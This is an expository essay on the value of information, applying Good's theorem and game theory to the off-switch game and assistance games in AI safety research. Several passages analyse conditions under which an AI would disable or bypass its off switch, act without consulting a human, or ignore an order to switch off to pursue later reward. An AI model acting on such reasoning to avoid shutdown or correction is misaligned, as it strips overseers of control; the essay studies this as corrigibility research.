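# Why information from a strategic human can be worth less than nothing to an AI

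## What information is worth, alone and among others

In decision theory, the value of information is a decision maker's expected payoff with a signal minus its expected payoff without one. A signal is anything the decision maker observes before choosing, such as a weather forecast, a blood test or a colleague's remark. A free signal never has a negative value for somebody who decides alone, but it can when several decision makers watch and react to one another.

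The difference matters for a proposal in AI safety to build AI systems that are unsure what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. In the best-known example, the off-switch game, an AI lets a human switch it off because it takes a press of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem about free information. But a human, unlike a thermometer, chooses what to signal, and may base that choice on how the AI will respond.

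### One decision maker

Suppose an AI can either take an action worth U or do nothing, which is worth 0. The AI knows only that U is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 2. Acting is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so without more information the AI should act.

Now suppose the AI learns whether U is positive or negative before it chooses. With probability 2/3, U is positive and the AI acts, getting 1 on average; otherwise it does nothing and gets 0. Its expected payoff is 2/3, so the information is worth 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Learning the exact value of U would be worth no more, since the AI's choice depends only on the sign.

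A true signal can also be worth nothing, even if it changes the AI's beliefs a good deal. Suppose the AI learns only whether U exceeds 1. If it does, the AI acts. If it does not, U lies between −1 and 1 and averages 0, so acting is no worse than doing nothing. The AI can act in both cases, as it would have without the signal, so its payoff doesn't change.

The general theorem needs two pieces of notation. Write P(s) for the probability of receiving signal s, and V(a, s) for the expected payoff of action a once s has come in. Without the signal the decision maker must pick one action for all cases; with it, one for each case:

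Without the signal: maxₐ Σₛ P(s) V(a, s)

With the signal: Σₛ P(s) maxₐ V(a, s)

The payoff with the signal is never lower than the payoff without it, because the best action for each signal does at least as well after that signal as any single action chosen for all of them. Schwarz sums up the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two payoffs are equal only when the same action is best, or tied for best, after every signal.

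The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in a three-page note in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence, when one based on less is just as correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that the better-informed choice has the higher expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument further back, to a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey found in the Cambridge archives in 1986.

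The mathematician David Blackwell had by then settled the related problem of when one signal is at least as good as another for every lone decision maker, whatever the stakes. He proved in the early 1950s that this holds exactly when the worse signal is a garbled copy of the better one, meaning that somebody could produce it by adding noise to the better one. In the running example, suppose a report of the sign of U is wrong with probability q. An AI that follows the report gets 2/3 − 5q/6. At q = 0.1 this is about 0.58, still better than acting blindly. At q = 0.2 it is 0.5, the same as acting blindly, so the report is worthless. If q rises somewhat further, the AI does best to ignore the report and act anyway, so the report's value stays at 0.

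### What the proof takes for granted

The argument depends on the decision maker being free to ignore the information. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave the theory its standard form, remarked that the person is "free to ignore the observation". Wheeler quotes this remark in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* and lists the argument's other conditions. The decision maker must be sure that it will choose the option with the highest expected payoff when the time comes, its preferences must not change in the meantime, and it must revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent that is unsure whether it will update correctly may have good reason to refuse information that is both free and relevant.

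Receiving the signal must also change nothing except beliefs. This condition fails in Schwarz's example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography but spoils the novel by looking up the culprit first.

Another of Schwarz's cases is closer to a game. A woman is about to choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out the window to check for rain. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If the predictor expected her to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing; otherwise the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she does not look, she will take the white box, which she expects to be worth $1 on average. If she looks, she will conclude that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which beforehand she expects to be worth only 50 cents on average. Schwarz assumes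 causal decision theory here, on which an act counts only for what it brings about. The weather has no bearing on what the boxes hold, but looking lowers her expected payoff because the predictor filled them according to whether she was likely to look.

### Several decision makers

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, what each knows when choosing, and a payoff to each for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in every situation it might face. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Two drivers approaching each other are in equilibrium if both keep to the right or both keep to the left.

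A player has private information when it knows something relevant to the payoffs and another player does not know it. For example, the seller of a used car knows about faults that the buyer does not. The seller's strategy must specify an action for each condition the car might be in, and the buyer can draw conclusions about the car from what the seller does.

Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome, as when two rescuers search for a lost hiker and neither cares who finds the hiker. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller both want a sale but at different prices. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which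 two people each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one picks the right place, that person keeps the treasure. Otherwise they share it equally. When neither knows where the treasure is, each can expect half of it. If only one learns the place, that person can expect three quarters. If both learn it, each can again expect half, so the value of the information to one player depends on who else receives it.

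The value of information also depends on how the other players respond to it. If they go on behaving exactly as before, the listener can treat them as a fixed part of the environment, and Good's proof still applies, so a signal that the listener may ignore is worth at least 0. If they know about the signal and adjust to it, the comparison is between two different games, each with its own equilibria. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points out that each game may have several equilibria, so someone has to choose which ones to compare, and that every player may react to a change in what one of them sees. The value can be negative even when each game has a single reasonable equilibrium, as when a firm earns less because it sees its rival's output before setting its own.

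In a common-payoff game, extra information cannot lower the best result the players can reach together, because they can still follow a joint plan that ignores it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) draws the same contrast between teams and games in general, where more information can hurt a player. In a two-player zero-sum game, information that reaches only one player cannot reduce the payoff that player can guarantee itself. Mattsson and colleagues therefore use games that are not zero-sum for their case of a well-meaning, well-informed AI whose known presence lowers the payoff of the player it helps.

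### Four ways a human's signal can disappoint

Let the signal in the running example now come from a human who knows U.

She may tell the AI nothing, either by sending the same message whatever U is or by picking her message at random. An AI that understands this learns nothing, acts, and gets its 0.5, so the signal is worth 0. Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and can't be verified. Such messages can be uninformative in this way when the sender has no reason to be truthful. This is the only one of the four disappointments that can't leave the AI worse off than silence would.

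Her signal may be binding, meaning that a press of the switch stops the AI whatever it then believes, or advisory, meaning that the AI weighs the press and may disregard it. A binding signal removes the freedom to ignore information that Savage assumed, so the guarantee no longer holds. If she stops every action, the AI gets 0, and the switch is worth −1/2 to it. If she stops exactly those actions for which U is positive, only the bad ones go through, so the AI gets −1/6 and the switch is worth −2/3. The same presses would do no harm if they were only advisory. An AI that knew her pattern, and could count on her to keep to it, would do the opposite of what she urged and get 2/3, as much as it would get with a friend's advice.

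An AI may also misread a signal that it is free to ignore. Suppose the human tosses a coin to decide whether to press, but the AI believes she presses exactly when U is negative. The AI then acts half the time, with no information about U, and gets 1/4 on average, when it would have got 1/2 by ignoring her. This can happen without anyone meaning harm. It is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the payoff that a decision maker expects by its own probabilities, and this AI expects 2/3.

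Finally, the AI's known readiness to listen may change what others do before any signal arrives. Suppose a contractor prepares the action and the human honestly reports the sign of U. On hearing that the AI will consult her first, the contractor takes less care, so that U now lies between −2 and 1. The AI consults her, acts one time in three, and gets 1/6 on average. If the contractor had expected no check, the AI would have got 1/2, so its readiness to listen leaves it 1/3 worse off. Once the careless work is done, though, the AI is still right to consult her, because acting blindly would bring −1/2 on average and doing nothing would bring 0. Her signal is worth 1/6 if the contractor's behaviour is taken as fixed, and −1/3 if the contractor's response is counted. The AI could avoid the loss only by committing in advance not to consult her, and the contractor would have to believe the commitment.

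### The assistance game

An assistance game is a common-payoff game between a human who knows her preferences and an AI that is uncertain of them and tries to satisfy them. Hadfield-Menell and others introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a version in which the human sees her current preference and acts, and the AI then acts after seeing her action but not the preference. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the two actions and the preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats an assistance game as a signalling game, in which an informed sender moves and an uninformed receiver responds, but here the receiver aims to maximise the sender's payoff. The off-switch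 game is a small assistance game in which the AI acts at once, switches itself off, or defers, meaning that it waits for the human's decision and abides by it.

Even when the human and the AI share a payoff, the human has reason to consider how the AI will interpret her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. She must place her next block at the side to build shape A, but can place it at the side or on top to build shape B. A robot that assumes she builds as though she were alone treats a block at the side as weak evidence of A. If it started out less than one-third confident in A, it will build B whatever she does. A strategic human, who chooses what to signal for its effect on the AI's behaviour, would always place the block on top when she wanted B, and a robot that expected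 this could treat a block at the side as proof of A.

Strategic behavior improves the signal here, provided the two players' strategies work well together, but finding such strategies can be hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient learning method can guarantee more than about 63% of the reward the best pair of strategies earns.

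Good's proof assumes that the decision maker can ignore the signal and that receiving it changes nothing else. In an assistance game, the signal is the human's move. She chooses it knowing that the AI will read it, and if she presses an off switch, the AI may be unable to overrule her. Does Good's theorem still guarantee that information won't lower the AI's expected payoff, and if so, how much of that guarantee would remain if the human's and the AI's payoffs differed slightly?

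## The case that an AI gains by letting a human switch it off

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the guarantee carries over to an off switch if the human shares the AI's payoff and decides well. Their argument answers an old worry that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep people away from the switch, because it cannot pursue the goal while it is off. Stuart Russell, one of the four authors, puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 Nate Soares and others looked for a goal that would leave an AI willing to let people switch it off, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI in an assistance game can have a positive reason to keep the switch working.

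### The game and its theorem

The AI has a plan that is worth U to the human. She knows U but can't write her preferences down for the AI, which has only a probability distribution over U. The AI moves first and acts at once (bypassing or disabling the switch), switches itself off or defers. Both players receive the same payoff:

| The AI's move | She would switch it off | She would let it go ahead |
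|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

Her choice affects the payoff only if the AI defers. Write π(U) for the probability that she lets a plan worth U go ahead, and E for an average over the AI's beliefs. The AI's incentive to defer, Δ, is its expected payoff from deferring minus its expected payoff from the better of its other two moves:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

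This is the value of her binding signal to the AI, with her way of deciding held fixed. The same quantity can be written as the smaller of two gains:

Δ = min{ E[−U (1 − π(U))], E[U π(U)] }

The AI's expected gain from deferring instead of acting at once is E[−U (1 − π(U))], the harm the human prevents by stopping bad plans minus the benefit she loses by stopping good ones. Its expected gain from deferring instead of switching itself off is E[U π(U)], the value of the plans she lets through.

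A rational human lets the plan go ahead when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The AI's gain from deferring to her, compared with acting at once, is therefore Pr(U < 0) times the average size of the loss she prevents. Compared with switching off, its gain is Pr(U > 0) times the average benefit of a good plan. Neither gain can be negative, so Δ can't be either. If the AI thinks the plan could be good or bad, both gains are positive, and deferring is strictly better than either alternative.

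In the running example, where U lies between −1 and 2, the plan is bad with probability 1/3 and loses 1/2 on average when it is, so deferring gains 1/6 over acting at once. The plan is good with probability 2/3 and gains 1 on average when it is, so deferring gains 2/3 over switching off. Acting at once is therefore the better alternative, and deferring improves on it by 1/6, the same amount the AI would gain by learning the sign of U for itself.

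The incentive grows with the AI's uncertainty and shrinks as the plan's average value moves away from 0 in either direction. If U could lie anywhere between −2.5 and 3.5, which doubles the spread but keeps the average at 0.5, the incentive rises from 1/6 to about 0.52. If U lies between −0.5 and 2.5, which keeps the original spread but raises the average to 1, the incentive falls to about 0.04. It reaches 0 once the AI is sure that the plan is good.

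The AI can gain even if it doesn't suspect that anything is wrong. If it is 99% sure that its plan is worth 1 and sees a 1% chance that the plan is worth −1, it still gains 0.01 by leaving the decision to her. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of Thorstad's dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat the thing, but it prefers to drop it once its owner has asked. Similarly, an AI may prefer to carry on as long as nobody presses the switch, and prefer to stop if somebody does.

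### Why a press counts as information

The comparison with Good's theorem works because the human's decision reveals the sign of U. The switch is binding, though, so the AI can't ignore her decision. The theorem's conclusion still holds if she is rational and has the same payoff as the AI, because she then makes the choice the AI would make if it learned the sign, and it loses nothing by being unable to overrule her. The AI can also choose not to consult her at all, so if it judges her reliability correctly, having the option to defer can't lower its expected payoff, even though deferring sometimes would.

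The reasoning fails if her choice is unrelated to U. Suppose she lets the plan go ahead with a fixed probability p, regardless of its value. Deferring then has an expected value of p times E[U], which is never more than the AI could get by choosing the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare her pressing the off switch in this case to a lightning strike, which would also switch the AI off without giving it any information about the plan.

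She must also be the AI's only source of that information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the conditions for the AI's deference, along with sound estimates of its own uncertainty, and acknowledges that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and only then decide. Suppose that she misjudges one plan in ten and that some records would reveal the sign of U without error. In the running example, deferring to her yields about 0.58, while disabling the switch and reading the records yields 0.67.

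### A human who makes mistakes

An autonomous car is driving a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and whether the child pressed the switch would depend little on how well the car was driving.

They model a person between this extreme and perfect rationality as "noisily rational". She lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability

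π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The human chooses at random when U is 0 and makes fewer mistakes the further U is from 0. The parameter β measures how error-prone she is, from perfectly rational as β approaches 0 to choosing at random as β grows without limit. With β = 0.5 in the running example, she wrongly stops a plan worth 1 about 12% of the time, and the AI's incentive to defer falls from 1/6 to about 0.07. The incentive vanishes at a β of about 0.8, where she would stop the same plan about 22% of the time. Above that value, the AI does better to act without asking.

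When the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive has a simple form:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of approving a plan rises with its worth, and C is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The subtracted term is what the AI would lose if she overruled it equally often but at random. The other term grows with the AI's uncertainty about U and with how closely her decisions follow U. An AI that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to a human who might err, so it will act on its own judgement.

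*The Veto Variable* reports a related result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. If people are not perfectly rational, an AI with a good model of a person can serve them better by working out their underlying preferences and acting on those than by following every order.

A designer might try to strengthen the incentive by making the AI less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulations in which customers' preferences varied and the AI received a noisy estimate of each customer's U. The average payoff was highest when the AI was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the AI defer more readily but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more plans to choose from. An AI that hardly knows which of many plans is best will often propose a poor one, which the human can only veto.

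Normal beliefs and this particular pattern of errors are convenient assumptions, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to remove them. They treat a person who sometimes errs as a rational player whose payoff Nature picks at random: sometimes it is her true payoff and sometimes its exact opposite. The AI then needs five numbers. These are the probability that the plan is good, the average worth of good plans and of bad ones, the probability r⁺ that she lets a good plan through, and the probability r⁻ that she stops a bad one. Deferring pays

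Pr(U ≥ 0) · r⁺ · E[U | U ≥ 0] + Pr(U < 0) · (1 − r⁻) · E[U | U < 0]

In the running example, this beats acting at once only if r⁻ > 4(1 − r⁺). Good plans are more common there than bad ones and matter more, so blocking them is the worse mistake. A human who catches every bad plan is worth consulting only if she stops fewer than a quarter of the good ones. If she catches only half of the bad plans, that limit falls to one in eight.

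Wängberg and colleagues present the result as covering any pattern of errors, but the formula is exact only if the human is no more accurate about large stakes than about small ones of the same sign. The noisily rational human doesn't meet this condition, because she errs more often when less is at stake. At β = 0.5, the AI's gain from deferring is about 0.07, but the estimate based on the five numbers is less than 0.01. An AI that relied on them alone would sometimes bypass a person whose judgement was worth having.

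### Questions that cost something

The theorem also assumes that asking doesn't lower the payoff. Freedman and Gleave (2022) object in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that the human must spend time and effort on each question while the AI waits. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games, and an AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.) If asking lowers the payoff by more than 1/6 in the running example, the AI should act without asking, even if she would answer perfectly.

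They describe a household robot that, before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion, asks whether it should switch itself off. The robot would rarely do anything unwelcome, but nobody would want it. An AI that weighs the burden of each question against its benefit will therefore sometimes take an action of uncertain value without giving anyone the chance to stop it.

Small penalties for communicating with the human matter most when the AI is confident. Without them, an AI that knows U is indifferent between deferring to a rational human and doing the right thing itself. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that any penalty makes such an AI prefer to act itself. They advise a human who values her off switch not to penalise the AI for communicating with her.

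Freedman and Gleave find another problem when the game lasts for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. The AI proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to switch off, but in their version of the game she can't force it to. The AI correctly concludes that the first action is bad, but it ignores the order because it might still earn up to 99 by staying on and proposing the other action. The problem disappears if she can also answer "wait", which rejects the action but keeps the AI running. An order to switch off then means that no better action is available, so the AI has no reason to disobey it.

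The repairs can interfere with each other. People are worse at judging a long plan than a single step, so an AI that submits long plans has more reason to distrust the answers. It could ask about one small step at a time, but the number of questions, and the burden of asking them, would grow in proportion to the length of the task.

In partial defence of assistance games, Freedman and Gleave observe that the disobedient AIs in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and rarely go ahead with an action the human has just rejected. Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure to one that always asks, provided it judges its own uncertainty accurately. But their examples are simple, and Freedman and Gleave leave to future work the question of how far an AI can depart from strict obedience before the results become dangerous.

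### The best joint policy

The off-switch theorem is one case of a broader result about common-payoff games. A joint policy gives each player a strategy, and the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected payoff. In the running example, the best joint policy is for the AI to defer and the human to stop exactly the bad plans, which gives an expected payoff of 2/3.

*Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) studies players who share a payoff and receive different signals about the situation before they play. It includes a theorem on when one set of signals allows at least as high a payoff as another. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) applies that theorem to off-switch games in which the human and the AI may each see only part of the situation. In these games, better information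 for either of them never lowers the payoff of the best joint policy.

"Better" means nearly what Blackwell meant by it for a single decision maker: the worse signals are garbled copies of the better ones. The players can then do at least as well with the better signals, because each of them could add the noise privately and follow the policy that was best for the worse signals. Conversely, if one set of signals is not a garbled copy of another in this sense, some game with a common payoff allows a higher payoff with the first set than with the second.

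With two players, the noise must also affect each player's signal separately, although the noise in both signals may depend on a shared coin flip that is unrelated to the situation. Otherwise, replacing the human's signal with a copy of the AI's would count as garbling, because it adds nothing to what the two know between them. Yet the copy might tell her something new and raise the payoff.

Garber and colleagues show that a larger vocabulary of messages also can't lower the best joint payoff, because the players can leave the extra messages unused. These results don't imply that better information makes the AI defer more often, especially if the AI knows things that the human doesn't.

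The guarantee covers only the best joint policy. In a common-payoff game, that policy is always an equilibrium, because a player who gained by changing strategy alone would raise the payoff for both, and that payoff is already at its maximum. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) therefore treats the best equilibrium payoff and the best achievable payoff in such games as equal. But there may also be worse equilibria. Cheap talk always allows an uninformative one, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* (2024) calls a babbling equilibrium.

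Players who fail to reach any equilibrium can do worse still. In the running example, suppose the human lights a lamp to warn that a plan is bad, but the AI takes it to mean approval. The AI then carries out only the bad plans and gets −1/6 on average. Both players want the same thing and her information is perfect, yet they would have done better without the lamp. An off switch is safer in this respect because pressing it stops the AI however the AI interprets the press. But an AI that wrongly expects her to press at random will act at once and never find out how well she would have judged.

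The players may also fail to find the best joint policy. Garber and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They therefore also consider a human who judges a plan only on her own evidence, ignoring what she could infer from the AI's decision to consult her. Giving this human better evidence can lower the shared payoff, even if the AI responds to her as well as possible.

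### Why the human has no reason to lie

In the original game, the human can communicate with the AI only by using the switch. Benavoli and colleagues let her send a message first, which raises the question of whether she would tell the truth. In their example, she wants a good risotto and gives the AI a list of her preferences between recipes, such as one amount of butter over another. The AI uses the list to estimate her taste and then considers a new recipe. It can adopt the recipe, keep the best one she already knows, or defer and let her choose.

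Their results agree with those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the AI is uncertain, and never optimal if she errs and the AI is certain. In 1,000 simulated games, each with a list of 30 comparisons containing random errors, AIs that kept track of their uncertainty about her taste sometimes deferred, while an AI that kept only a single best estimate never did.

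Benavoli and colleagues also prove that an honest message is always her best one. The AI is trying to maximise her payoff, so she has nothing to gain by misleading it about that payoff. For example, if she is rational and reports honestly, the AI can leave the final choice to her, and she picks whichever recipe she likes better, so no lie could get her a better meal.

This last step assumes that deferring to her doesn't lower the payoff. If it did, an AI with an honest but incomplete list might adopt a recipe that she would have rejected. She might then do better to choose comparisons that exaggerate her dislike of that recipe. Sharing a payoff with the AI removes her reason to work against it, but she may still choose her signals for their effect, like Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block builder.

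In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues discuss the exception of a human who errs at random. Suppose she would enjoy the new recipe more, but a passing lapse of judgement would make her pick the old one if the AI asked. They argue that her best message would mislead the AI into believing the old recipe is better, so that its estimate matched her choice. They add that she would have to know about her lapse in advance.

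This advice is right only if we judge the outcome by her momentary preference. The payoffs in their model depend on her underlying taste, and by that standard she should persuade the AI to adopt the new recipe without asking her. Either way, a human who can foresee her own mistakes has a reason to influence what the AI believes. Benavoli and colleagues expect this reason to disappear if the two players meet repeatedly, because a message that helps with one mistake won't help with the next. They leave the proof to later work and assume that the human is honest in the rest of their analysis.

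### The shared objective

All these results assume that the human and the AI have the same goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing the AI with an employee. An employee has interests of their own, so a company has to find wages and rules that make them act in the company's interest. They argue that an AI has no such interests to begin with, and that a conflict arises only because its designers can't write down an objective that produces the right behaviour in every situation.

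Their theorem depends on the shared objective when the human decides whether to stop the plan. She stops it exactly when U is negative because U is her payoff as well as the AI's. The theorem of Lehrer and colleagues also depends on a shared objective, because only players with a common payoff can agree on which joint policy is best.

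## The case that a player can lose by being known to listen

When players' interests differ, true and free information can lower a player's equilibrium payoff, even if she can ignore it. Mattsson and colleagues trace this observation to a 1960 work by the economist Thomas Schelling. The player loses because the others find out that she is better informed and change what they do, and this change hurts her more than the information helps her.

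In the following examples, the value of information is a player's equilibrium payoff with the information minus their equilibrium payoff without it, so it includes the effect of the other players' response.

### Seeing a rival's move

Two firms make the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to make. If they make q in total, the price is 1 − q. A firm that expects its rival to make x does best to make (1 − x)/2. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 1/3 in equilibrium, so the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9.

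Now suppose one firm, the follower, sees the quantity x chosen by the other, the leader, before setting its own. The leader knows that the follower will respond with (1 − x)/2, so it can make the follower produce less by producing more itself. The leader makes 1/2 and the follower makes 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, the leader earns 1/8 and the follower earns 1/16. Seeing the leader's quantity first has cut the follower's profit by 44%.

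The follower would like to convince the leader that it will make 1/3 whatever it sees, because the leader would then make 1/3 as well. But if the leader makes 1/2 anyway, a follower that sticks to 1/3 earns only 1/18, which is less than 1/16. As Bertschinger and colleagues explain, the follower can't credibly ignore what it sees. It is still free to ignore it, as Savage's argument requires, but it would earn less by doing so. Good's theorem doesn't protect the follower, because the leader's quantity depends on whether the follower is looking.

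Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that in almost every game, some small change would give a player more information and a lower payoff, unless something restricts which changes are possible. In some games, a change can give all players less information and higher payoffs. These results don't show how often rivals are to blame, though, because the results also depend on how information is measured. Bertschinger and colleagues measure it by how much a signal shifts the probabilities on average, and one signal can shift them more than another but help the player less.

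An AI with no rivals can gain less from a signal that carries more information. In the running example, U is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 2. Learning whether U is positive provides about 0.92 bits of information and raises the AI's expected payoff to 2/3. Learning whether U exceeds 1/2 provides a full bit but raises the expected payoff only to 0.625.

### Learning the state of the world

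A player can also lose by learning a fact that no player controls. Mattsson and colleagues give an example in which a well-meaning AI privately tells a person the truth. The person, called the defender, faces an attacker. The world is in state A or state B with equal probability. The defender guesses the state or declines to guess, and at the same time the attacker chooses L or R. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first:

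| The defender's move | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a guess is right half the time, so guessing earns the defender an average of −4 against L and −3 against R. Declining earns 1 against L and 3 against R. The defender therefore declines, the attacker chooses R, and the defender gets 3.

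Now suppose an AI knows the state, can tell the defender privately, and wants what is best for the defender. Whichever move the attacker makes, the defender gets 1 more from a correct guess than from declining, so the AI reveals the state and the defender guesses correctly. The attacker foresees this and switches to L, because R gives the attacker nothing against a correct guess. The defender now gets 2 instead of 3. The attacker gets 1 with or without the AI, so nobody gains from having it.

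The advice is sound. If the attacker's move stayed fixed, the advice would raise the defender's payoff by 1, but the attacker's switch from R to L lowers it by 2. The attacker only needs to know that the defender has such an adviser, and doesn't have to overhear the advice or know the state.

The AI can't solve the problem by deciding to keep quiet. Once it has seen the state, speaking helps the defender whatever the attacker does, so an AI that cares only about the defender's payoff will speak. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the defender would get 3 again if the AI could commit beforehand to saying nothing useful and the attacker believed the commitment.

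The loss can be larger when the AI can speak only in public. In another of their games, the defender is strong or weak with equal probability, and the AI can prove to everybody which it is. The attacker then chooses how hard to attack:

| The defender's type | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker that doesn't know the defender's type expects a payoff of 1/2 from a major attack, 3/2 from a minor one and 1 from staying away, so it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

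With the AI present, a strong defender does better, because the AI proves that the defender is strong and the attacker stays away. But the AI would have spoken up for a strong defender, so if it says nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 otherwise, or −3.5 on average. The defender has no choice to make in this game, so it can't use the information, and it is harmed because the AI's readiness to speak makes silence informative to the attacker.

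### News that destroys insurance

Two farmers each have one field. They know that one field will yield 100 sacks of grain and the other none, and that either is equally likely to be the productive one. Having x sacks is worth √x to a farmer, so each extra sack is worth less than the one before, and both farmers dislike risk. If they agree beforehand to split the harvest equally, each is sure to get 50 sacks, which are worth about 7.07.

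Suppose a reliable forecast tells both farmers which field will be lucky before they can agree to share the harvest. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore has an even chance of a harvest worth 10 (the square root of 100 sacks) or 0, which averages 5. A guaranteed 25 sacks would also be worth 5, so the forecast harms each farmer as much as losing half of the 50 sacks that sharing would have guaranteed.

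The standard reference for this effect is Hirshleifer (1971), *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Hirshleifer asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell everybody at once which future would come about, and concluded that it should pay nothing. *social value of homo economicus* (2009), a blog post quoting the passage, objects that this conclusion contradicts common sense and experience.

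The objection is fair when people can use a forecast to prepare. In the example, the farmers can do nothing with the forecast except refuse to share. If it let the lucky farmer raise the harvest above 200 sacks, both farmers would prefer to have it, even if they never shared.

The farmers lose their insurance even if only one hears the forecast, as long as the other knows it. The informed farmer would offer to share only after hearing bad news, so the other would take the offer as proof that their own harvest will be good, and turn it down. Both again expect 5. The farmer with access to the forecast would gladly promise not to listen, but the promise is useless unless the other farmer can check it.

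### Ignorance as a commitment

A player that suffers because others know it is informed may gain by making itself visibly unable to learn. *Thomas C. Schelling's “Strategy of Conflict”*, a selection of passages from Schelling's book, includes the example of a firm that hands its unpaid debts to a collecting agency and so makes itself "unavailable to hear pleas or threats". If the firm listened, it might find it worthwhile to accept half the money from a debtor who pleaded poverty, and debtors who knew this would have a reason to plead. Threatening a player that can't hear is also pointless, whether the threat is to default on a debt or to switch off an AI.

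*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies a related economic result to AI. The result comes from a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's preferred choice in practice. A boss with formal authority can overrule an employee only if she has enough information. An employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. By staying uninformed, the boss credibly commits not to intervene, and the employee may then work harder to find out what she needs to know.

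Suppose an employee can find a workable project, but doing so lowers his payoff by 3. The project he would choose is worth 5 to him and 8 to his boss. She would prefer a different one that is worth 10 to her and nothing to him. If neither finds a project, both get nothing.

If the boss never looks into the matter, the employee does the research, because he expects to gain 5 from it and gives up only 3 to do it, and the boss gets 8. If she instead does her own research and finds her preferred project half the time, the employee can expect only 2.5 from his, which is less than the 3 he would give up, so he does none. The boss then gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 5 on average, which leaves her 3 worse off even though her own research is free and accurate.

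Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the model to AI by putting the human in the boss's place and the AI in the employee's. Researchers who study how human control affects a robot's behaviour usually assume that the robot predicts interventions from what people have done before. In this model, the AI's beliefs about what the human knows would also matter. Designers might then have to balance giving people the information they need for meaningful oversight against how that information affects the AI's performance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether people could have information about a robot's performance that the robot ignores.

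They describe these implications as speculative. The argument concerns an AI that strategically pursues a reward function different from what people want. An AI in an assistance game has no project of its own to protect, so the human being well informed would give it no reason to work less.

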